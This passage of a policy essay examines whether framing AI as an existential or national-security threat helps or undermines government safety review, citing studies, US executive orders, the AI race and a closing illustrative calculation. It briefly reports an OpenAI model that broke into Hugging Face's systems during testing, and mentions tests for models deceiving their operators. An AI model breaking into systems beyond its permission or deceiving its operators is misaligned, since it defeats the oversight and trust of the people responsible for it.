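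A country with a lead in AI would find it hard to stop and use the time for safety. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans were not close to having one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left for that reason, and almost nobody followed. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead. GideonF uses both examples to argue that officials who think they are in a race tend to go on thinking so. To use a lead for safety, they would have to desecuritize AI after spending years convincing everyone that it was a matter of survival.

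That is a good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's plan, but it does not show that every appeal to national security leads to acceleration. The reply itself makes an exception for cases where people see AGI as the threat. A government that cares only about its own nation would still have reason for restraint if it concluded that an AI system nobody can control would destroy that nation along with the rest.

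In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the major AI powers deter one another from building destabilizing systems by threatening to sabotage them. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, compares the proposal to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction and objects to treating AI this way. The plan could certainly go wrong, since a sabotage campaign between nuclear powers is not a safe form of arms control. But it is meant to stop a dangerous project, and its reasoning is entirely about national security.

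Companies would have their own reasons to race even if officials in Washington and Beijing stopped talking about national survival. The forum summary *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* repeats an image from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement.

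### How much can ten cases show?

Sears counts a securitizing move as a failure even when states accept the claim, if they then do too little about it. A move that convinced every government on earth to take a threat seriously would therefore count as a failure if the resulting treaty didn't work. One problem with this is that macrosecuritization failure then leaves humanity in danger by definition.

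GideonF relied on this in writing that national securitization is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to failure. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. GideonF conceded that the wording was poor and the definition "quite slippery", because states might act effectively even when macrosecuritization had failed.

This objection does not refute Sears's central claim, because whether national fears caused the failures is a historical question. But a fair test has to use evidence other than the outcome to establish which story leaders believed. A historian who infers from the collapse of the Baruch Plan that national fears must have won has assumed the claim is true. For 1946 there is separate evidence, such as Stalin's earlier order to build a bomb, but other cases may be less well documented.

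Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 counts as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Sears defines success by whether the response was sufficient, and it is hard to see how the convention meets that test. Belfield also wonders why the dissertation leaves out the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union placed on missile defenses, which seem an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

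Ten cases is a small sample, and some of them overlap, since four are about nuclear weapons and two are about the climate. The AI case is also still unfolding. Sears studied only three of the cases in depth (atomic energy, biological weapons and AI) and used three conditions to explain the results. With so few cases, several other explanations would fit about as well.

The most awkward alternative explanation is that leaders' willingness to give up a technology depends entirely on how useful it is. The atomic bomb was the most powerful weapon anyone had ever built, and fossil fuels powered the world economy, whereas CFCs had substitutes. When a technology offers a decisive advantage, leaders are likely both to talk about national security and to refuse to give it up, so the talk may result from the refusal rather than cause it. This explanation is probably partly right, which is discouraging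 for AI because most governments expect it to be extremely useful. Changing the language would then achieve less than GideonF hopes, though it could still have some effect, especially while leaders are undecided about what the technology is for.

### When national interest serves everyone

A country's pursuit of national security can both help and harm global security. Nuclear deterrence may well make major wars less frequent, which benefits everyone, but it makes the worst possible war far more destructive. Those who benefit also pass much of the risk on to other countries and later generations, as *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* points out. Each government can reasonably think that deterrence benefits its own citizens during its own term, even as the risk accumulates.

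National security also depends on protecting humanity, because no state would survive a severe nuclear winter intact. Lewis-Jones concludes that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states present them as part of their own national interest. This is compatible with Sears's view that the national story is the main obstacle, because a state can pursue its interests without declaring that a rival threatens its existence. Belfield, who admired Sears's work, draws from it the lesson that "existential security is national security".

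Biological weapons are the clearest case of national interest leading to restraint. Britain let its offensive program lapse in the 1950s. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for the Soviets to do the same and more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Nixon spoke of the danger to mankind, but his administration's reasons were largely practical. Biological weapons were unpredictable on the battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Continuing the research might also have shown poorer countries a cheap way to threaten American cities.

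A purely national calculation therefore made the world safer and helped make a treaty possible. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet leadership calculated differently and cheated. National self-interest restrained only the countries whose leaders thought the weapons were not worth having.

Governments could come to see advanced AI as they saw anthrax if they decided that they could not control it or that rivals would never let them finish building it. GideonF thinks states might give up a race they believed nobody could win. At present, most governments seem to expect AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, which no one expected of anthrax.

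## How AI has been described, as a threat or as a risk

Whether governments restrain AI depends partly on how people describe it to them. Someone who warns that AI could cause extinction may want emergency measures or just better inspections. The Copenhagen School's original theory accounts well for calls for emergency measures but rather badly for calls for inspections, because it describes little between emergency measures and ordinary bargaining.

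### Threats and risks

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed the term *riskification* for the second approach, which frames an issue as a risk that people can manage through precaution and routine rules instead of a threat they have to defeat. A threat causes harm directly, whereas a risk consists of conditions that make harm possible. A river about to burst its banks is a threat to a town and may require soldiers with sandbags. Houses on the flood plain and a neglected dike put the town at risk even in a dry summer, and the remedy is planning rules and regular maintenance. Corry calls riskification "second-order" security and associates it with long-term precaution.

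Most dangers from AI can be described as either a threat or a risk. Suppose a new model is good at breaking into computer systems, including those that run a country's power grid. One official says that a hostile state will use such models to black out the country, so the government must take control of them now. Another says that models with these skills are becoming common while the grid runs on old software, and wants developers to test models before release and grid operators to fix their systems. A third sees the grid as one budget item among many, and asks whether the money would do more good in hospitals.

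Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, compared these ways of speaking, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their comparison for AI:

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm that could destroy something valuable | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
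| What the speaker wants | Defense against the threat | Better management and more resilience | The most benefit, after weighing other goods |
| What the description can justify | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

Safety review fits the description of AI as a risk, because a test before release is a precaution against harm that may never happen.

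Scholars disagree about whether riskification is a kind of securitization. Corry says it is not. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, place it on a scale between normal policymaking and full securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly write of "risk-based securitization". Corry's usage is clearer for questions about safety review, because the wider usage, like Floyd's definition, could cover both requiring a safety test and waiving it.

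The Dutch response to flooding shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government is treating something as a threat or as a risk. Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, analyzed 19 policy documents, taking words such as "urgent", "survival" and "emergency" to indicate a threat and words such as "probability", "resilience" and "precaution" to indicate a risk. Officials wrote about flooding largely as a risk, which they did not do for heat or drought. Yet the country also has a special flood law, a commissioner to carry it out and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year. Mees and Surian see these arrangements as a sign of securitization that predates climate policy. The arrangements look more like ordinary legislation and budgeting, and if so, governments can spend heavily on a risk without declaring an emergency.

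However, the Dutch had already seen their rivers flood in 1993 and 1995. Sweden also began treating climate adaptation as a matter of risk only after extreme weather in 2005, according to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute, and its national strategy followed only in 2018. Advocates of AI safety review want similar precautions against a catastrophe that has never happened.

Riskification has its own dangers. Barquet and colleagues studied four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and found that it turned climate adaptation into a technical matter, with limited urgency and little attention to its wider effects on society. They warn that this can weaken democracy as much as an emergency does, but less visibly. AI testing could have the same effect if developers and evaluators set the acceptable level of danger in documents that hardly anyone else read.

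### What the public warnings ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", a question quoted by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the claims speculative. The letter comes fairly close to the threat pattern because it described what people stood to lose, called for immediate action, and asked developers to stop an activity altogether.

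Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that many prominent scientists and executives signed. The signatories called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as threat language on behalf of humanity because the signatories named extinction, called for urgent action and compared AI with dangers that have led to exceptional measures in the past.

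This classification is debatable. The signatories wrote "risk" twice and never wrote "threat" or "urgent". They named no enemy and asked for no particular measure, let alone an extraordinary one. The comparison with pandemics does little to settle the question, since governments fight pandemics with emergency powers but also with routine measures such as vaccination schedules and laboratory rules. The sentence is best read as a claim about survival that doesn't specify a remedy. This probably made it easier to sign, but it also left politicians free to choose the remedy themselves.

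The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. In Beijing the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", which is about as strong as the CAIS sentence. But they added that research and a "prudent international governance regime" could deal with most of the danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the IDAIS statements as risk language, and this seems right, because the proposed remedy is regulation.

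The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, is harder to classify as describing a threat or a risk. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Banning a leading industry's main project would be drastic, and people who want a ban are not weighing safety against speed. However, governments often ban dangerous products through ordinary laws and treaties, as they did with CFCs. Requiring public support also fits badly with an emergency, in which leaders generally act first and seek approval later. The signatories seem to be asking for an extreme precaution rather than emergency powers, although enforcing a ban in every country might well require some.

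### How American officials have described AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer the most detailed evidence on official language. They collected 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

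The code "risk" appears 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times, or about three to one. The ratio is more than nine to one (66 to 7) in combination with "regulation", but only 27 to 20 in combination with "protect". This is some evidence that people who write about rules tend to think in terms of risks, and that "threat" comes up more readily when they write about protecting something.

The sharpest contrast is between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" accounted for 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" accounted for 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. "Risk" made up another 42.24% of the order's codings.

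Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the type of institution explains much of the difference, since a security commission has reason to look for adversaries, while the White House has to run a whole government. They also consider a political explanation, because most of the threat-oriented texts they studied date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-oriented ones from Biden's. Comparing these two documents can't separate the explanations, because they come from different institutions under different presidents, and ChatGPT appeared in the years between them. Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies is some evidence for the institutional explanation, since by the researchers' account it leaned toward risk.

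But another of their texts suggests that neither explanation is needed. The 2020 report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* came from the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan office that is neither a defense agency nor part of any administration. Yet "militarization" made up 43.7% of the report's codings, presumably because military matters were its subject.

The same problem affects the government texts as a group. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their sample cannot show how common security language is in government as a whole. They did include texts that contradicted their argument, and two of the 25 fit neither pattern, including a September 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. However, they do not report checking whether a second person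 would have coded the passages the same way. Their study is good evidence that American officials have used both vocabularies, but weaker evidence about why they did so.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the second Trump administration published in July 2025, mixes the two framings. It says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it. On that basis, it recommends removing regulations that slow AI down and exempting some data center projects from detailed environmental review, but also having the government's own AI testing center evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. The rhetoric is about a rival, but most of the measures are normal politics, such as permits, funding and procurement rules.

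### What officials mean by "safety"

Governments that agree AI should be safe may still want to test different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They measured which words appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones.

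They conclude from this and other patterns that the three governments are in effect regulating different objects. EU officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate. American officials treat it as an engineering system that should work reliably, and leave much of the detail to sectors such as finance and education. Chinese officials treat it as part of the infrastructure of society and pay particular attention to the content it produces. If this is right, a model could pass a Chinese review for its effect on social order without anyone having checked whether it deceives its operators. An agreement between the powers to require "safety testing" would leave them still to settle most of what to test for.

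The American result is shaky, though. The word "safety" appears only 26 times in the US texts, against 154 in the EU texts, and the published counts suggest that "robustness" appears just once, near "safety". The European link with "health" is based on far more text but may partly reflect a stock phrase in the EU's AI Act about health, safety and fundamental rights. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the contrast with the English texts may come from translation.

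Guo and Zhang also assume from the start that all three governments have securitized AI, but their findings fit riskification better. Product assessments, rules for particular sectors, content labels and registration with a regulator are all routine procedures, and none requires suspending a rule.

### Were audiences persuaded?

Many people share the worry but don't give it much priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite polls in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. People have reacted to the prospect of nuclear war in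 much the same way.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages might move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 people in the United States. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose, while an ordinary rating scale lets them rate everything as important.

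Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that they have not tested them for AI.

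The result is better supported than the explanations for it, but it has limits. The test ranked messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message could strongly affect the theme's result. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The survey also closed the day before the superintelligence statement came out, so it cannot show whether a concrete demand would have done better than a general warning.

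Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This may suggest that some people who are unmoved by warnings of a threat to humanity would respond to a more familiar kind of threat. If so, advocates who want a bigger audience will be somewhat tempted to use the language of national security.

Some political leaders have been more receptive than the public. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known people giving such warnings, to help lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, CAIS helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing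 and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In the terms Roe used for the Iraq war, von der Leyen gave moral support, since she endorsed the claim about extinction. But she used it to argue for international cooperation and expert advice, which are not extraordinary measures. SB 1047 came closer to receiving formal support but failed at the last step. Even if it had become law, it would have been a new regulation passed in the normal way. These cases are much clearer evidence that elites accepted AI as a danger than that anyone accepted it as an emergency.

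Bareis and colleagues also argue that existential warnings reached the center of US policymaking through the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance. This is a poor example because Andreessen is a prominent critic of such warnings, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

The gap between public and elite opinion matters for safety review. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters care little about an issue, officials and organized interests largely decide what happens to it. If a review requirement depends on the support of a few officials, it can easily be lost when they leave or change their minds, because few voters will complain.

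### Which demands need securitization?

Advocates can get much of what they want without persuading anyone that AI threatens human survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report their training methods and test results. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers accept similar duties as a normal part of business.

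However, they think securitization would probably be needed before a government or international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. They also mention more extreme possibilities, such as mass surveillance to stop people from developing destructive technologies. Securitization can also lead to faster AI development. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence.

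Registration may not need securitization. Governments register cars, aircraft and laboratories that handle dangerous germs without first declaring an emergency. The IDAIS scientists asked for compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold in their Oxford statement, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify as risk language. Control is more likely to need securitization, because a power to stop private companies from training any sufficiently capable model would go far beyond how governments usually treat software, and legislators might not grant it unless they thought the danger was extreme.

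Officials can also use security powers for a measure that does not need them. Biden's reporting requirement resembled ordinary regulation, but its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed during the Korean War. Biden therefore did not have to ask Congress for a new law. Because no new law required the reporting, Trump could end the requirement by revoking Biden's order, which he did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

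## The argument that extinction warnings can undo safety review

Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months, and Trump ended it without declaring an emergency. Some critics of extinction warnings fear a less obvious way of losing safety review, in which the alarm that helped to create a review later helps officials to set it aside. Pieced together from writing on securitization and on the AI race, the argument runs as follows:

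1. Advocates persuade decision-makers that AI is a matter of survival.
2. People who believe this will accept extraordinary measures, but the belief does not settle which ones.
3. The choice of measures passes to the executive and the security agencies.
4. Those officials judge a rival's lead in AI to be a greater danger than AI itself.
5. They come to see safety review as a dangerous delay, and waive it.

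All of this could happen in good faith. An official could fully believe the CAIS statement, worry that China will build the dangerous system first, and conclude that an American company can't spend three months on tests. But the argument holds only if all five steps happen. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, should give the whole sequence only about a one-in-three chance.

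### Have decision-makers accepted the warnings?

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), rich technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade trying to convince elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserves their attention. The money also paid to train people who found work in AI labs, think tanks and the federal government.

Some of them reached positions that mattered. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* relies on reporting by WIRED to trace the Biden administration's October 2022 controls on chip exports to a handful of people. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's thinking. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI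 specialists in Congress and federal agencies. (The foundation is Transformer's main funder too, which if anything makes this unflattering account more credible.)

Donald Trump, who has the most power over federal safety review, is the obvious counterexample because he rejected the warnings. In September 2026 he dismissed a new round of them, as The Queenslander's *Trump downplays AI risks as ‘things that won’t happen’* (2026) reported. A day later he called fears of extinction a "hoax" and said the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the United States itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Other audiences disagreed. Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) described AI company staff, American lawmakers and the EU all calling for limits within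 the same week.

So if Trump waives a safety test, it will not be because advocates convinced him that AI might kill everyone. A defender of the argument could make a weaker claim, that advocates need only convince officials that AI is enormously powerful. Trump does seem to think so. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* that in July he called AI "bigger than anything ever was". He was then considering tighter controls because OpenAI had disclosed that, during testing, one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

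The weaker premise is easier to defend, but it gives advocates a much smaller role. Investors, generals and AI companies' marketing departments also tell politicians that AI is powerful, and a real break-in probably does more to convince them than any open letter.

### What the belief permits, and who decides

According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, securitization tends to move the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable, toward more radical options. They give no reason to think the window moves only toward caution. An official who accepts that AI could end human life might support a licensing agency, a ban on the largest training runs, or a crash program to build the technology first.

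However, Bright's work on counter-terrorism showed that audiences rarely agree to whatever measures are proposed. The description of a threat also rules out some remedies. A health minister who learns that a drug may be killing patients can ban it, restrict it or order more trials, but would struggle to defend selling it untested. Similarly, nobody can argue from "AI may kill us all" to "test it less" without adding a claim about a rival. Any remedy can be defended only once somebody has redefined the threat as China's AI rather than AI in general. The second premise is therefore weaker than it looks, because it depends on the fourth.

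The premise that the choice passes to security officials has better support. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that concern about AI already involves the Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. Agencies like these can classify their evidence, which leaves outsiders no good way to judge whether a waiver was reasonable.

In the United States, though, little federal review remained. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued an order of his own that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended safety testing requirements. A president who can do this in his first week does not need an emergency to avoid review. The third premise matters more when a legislature has written the review into law, because an official who wants to skip the review must then find a waiver clause or claim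 some special power.

### Is a rival's lead the greater danger?

Some American officials have said explicitly that losing the AI race threatens national survival. In July 2025 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, told an AI summit that the administration had identified "two existential threats": Iran getting a nuclear weapon, and losing the AI arms race. The campaign group Climate Power, which publicized the remark, wrote in *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race* that Burgum had declared AI an existential threat. That is close to the opposite of what he said, since the threat he named was losing the race.

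Sears found that great powers usually put the nation first in such cases. The Manhattan Project, begun out of fear of a German bomb, is the best-known precedent. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft paper, worries about a catastrophe persisted right up to the first atomic test in July 1945, which went ahead anyway.

Extinction warnings may push officials the same way, whatever the advocates intend. A machine that could kill everyone could presumably also defeat any army, if its owners kept control of it. Nature's editors complained in a 2023 editorial that the "spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" fuels competition between nations and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

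But officials who fear AI itself can try to obstruct China instead of accelerating America. UnHerd (2025) describes Washington's China hawks as split between these two approaches, and observes that officials lean toward obstruction the more they worry about existential risk from AI. They see little point in beating China to a system that nobody can control. Obstruction mostly means withholding chips and know-how, which does not require dropping any safety test at home.

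The last two administrations fit this pattern. By Transformer's account, important members of the Biden administration thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon and give its owner lasting dominance. The administration restricted chip exports and made developers report their test results. The Trump administration ended the testing requirements. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips.

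The officials who worried more about advanced AI kept more safety review, and the less worried administration deregulated, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Two administrations are weak evidence, especially since Democrats are generally more willing to regulate business, but anyone who thinks fear of AI leads to waivers still has to explain this difference.

Obstruction can still damage safety review abroad. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, as the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

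### When does a test become a delay?

Researchers were warning about corner-cutting well before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered whether talk of a race would encourage people to skimp on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. They treated the talk as a risk in addition to the race itself, and looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. Chatham House (2023) similarly predicted that states might sidestep some ethical rules entirely if an advantage seemed urgent enough.

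Opponents of safety rules have since used the race in roughly this way. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, the California testing bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Sacks said it showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's order. He complained that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

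Here an official cites a rival's progress to justify ending a safety requirement, which is nearly what the fifth premise describes. But the Republican platform had promised the previous July to repeal the order, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked it. China's progress gave Sacks a good justification for a decision his side had already made.

The more serious difficulty is that security officials may want the tests. In the spring of 2026 the government concluded that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was good enough at finding ways to break into computers to be a national security risk. Platformer reports that the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. The administration considered licensing the most powerful models before settling on a much milder order in June, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.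 Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that fears biological weapons and therefore makes developers limit what their models can do in biology. These limits would also make other countries safer, even though the government imposed them for its own security.

Security agencies can also waive requirements themselves, as the Pentagon's waiver board shows. This may depend on whether they can use the results of a review. Security officials have a use for a review that shows what a model could do to government networks, but they tend to see one that only satisfies somebody else's rule as paperwork.

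Treating AI safety as a security issue could save some tests and lose others. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that the change might narrow the institute's focus, because "safety" covers things that go wrong by themselves, while "security" usually implies an attacker. Tests for hacking and bioweapons fit the new name more easily than tests of whether a model deceives its operators, which matter most to many people who worry about extinction.

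### Khlaaf and Myers West on lowered thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the most detailed case that talk of existential threats has already weakened safety standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group generally critical of the technology industry. They write mainly about AI in weapons, intelligence and critical infrastructure, where engineers have followed strict rules for decades.

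Their model for setting such rules is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. To settle how safe is safe enough, Starr thought that engineers should calculate the risks and that society, through its democratic institutions, should decide which to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Modern engineering standards also set numerical limits, and at the strictest common level a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times someone needs it. Engineers then write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

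Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", or using established safety terms without their established meaning. A company may write a safety case to show that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability of one. It may also test the model's general abilities, but Khlaaf and Myers West consider such tests nearly useless for judging a military system. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular design against particular requirements.

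Khlaaf and Myers West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. The task force chose general capability tests over established defense methods, and its work ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and Myers West believe that talk of an arms race and of existential risk is used to excuse such choices, since an unreliable system looks tolerable if the alternative is national defeat. They also think this talk has discredited the word "safety". Vance could dismiss safety as hand-wringing while praising reliable power plants, even though traditional safety engineering made those plants reliable.

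This process differs from the one in the five premises. A weak test replaces a strong one without anyone granting a waiver, and the power to decide goes to companies rather than to security agencies. This may be more worrying, because a waiver leaves a record that somebody made an exception.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a weaker case that extinction warnings caused any of this. They treat the arms race and existential risk as a single pretext, but the arms race alone is enough to explain most of their examples. They do not show that Task Force Lima relied on fears of extinction. Their most serious example, the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, has no obvious connection with such fears. Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race, which even suggests that rivalry need not erode standards.

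They also call the dangerous capabilities "speculative", a description that was easier to defend in 2025 than after the break-in at Hugging Face. General capability tests are designed to find such abilities. Their complaint about military standards still holds, because a model can be excellent at hacking and still be bad at telling a combatant from a civilian. For military uses, they want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the acceptable level of risk, and the armed forces to keep their existing standards.

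### Where the race story came from

Safety advocates did not invent the AI race. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) found Putin's view commonplace in the world's capitals. Companies had also found the idea of a race useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to a New Yorker report repeated by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in government funding for the company in 2017, telling American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

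Some of the earliest objections came from people who study existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh was running Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he co-wrote the 2018 paper. He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so the paper and the article are not independent sources. More recently, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), also at Cambridge, published a collection of essays against treating AI as a race for supremacy.

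Advocates do bear some responsibility for a later version of the story. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, policymakers in Washington took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance. These ideas had circulated for years among people who worry about existential risk. They turn an open-ended commercial rivalry into a race with a finish line, where a three-month delay for testing matters far more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned about the dangers of AI and also argued that China must not build powerful AI first. By September 2026 this had won him little favor with Trump, who attacked him for wanting to slow down.

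### Borrowing, permitting and causing

Critics often run together three claims: that officials borrow the advocates' words, that warnings make exceptions acceptable, and that warnings cause waivers.

Borrowing is the easiest to look for, but similar words are weak evidence of it. Burgum's "existential" may sound like AI safety language, but politicians have long talked about nuclear weapons in this way (The Nation, 2025). People can also use a word while rejecting the warning attached to it. "Superintelligence" became familiar largely through writers who feared it. Yet in September 2026 Trump promised to speed up "super intelligence" while assuring the public that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

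Researchers could test whether extinction warnings make exceptions acceptable to audiences. They might show one group an extinction warning and another an ordinary argument for product testing, then ask both whether the government should skip a test to stay ahead of China. Trippenbach and colleagues instead studied which messages would move people to act. Existential risk came last, which makes a large effect on the public somewhat unlikely but provides little evidence about officials.

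To show that warnings cause waivers, a critic would need a case in which officials waived a review that they would otherwise have kept. A speech about survival is not enough, because officials can choose their reasons after they decide, as Sacks did. Better evidence would be an internal memo in which officials cited the danger of extinction to overrule the testers, or a pattern in which the officials most worried about AI granted the most waivers. If anything, the contrast between Biden and Trump suggests the opposite pattern.

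Any of the three can be true without the others. A warning might frighten an official into racing even if the official never repeats it. Or the warnings might lead voters to accept a waiver that officials had already decided on for commercial reasons.

### An illustrative calculation

Even if existential warnings make waivers more common, advocates might do well to use them, provided the warnings also make a government more likely to adopt safety review. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

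Let *a* be the probability that a government adopts review, and *w* the probability that officials waive it on an occasion when it matters. The probability of "effective review", meaning that review exists and takes place on such an occasion, is then *a* × (1 − *w*).

| Framing | Adoption (*a*) | Waiver rate (*w*) | Effective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
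| Ordinary | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

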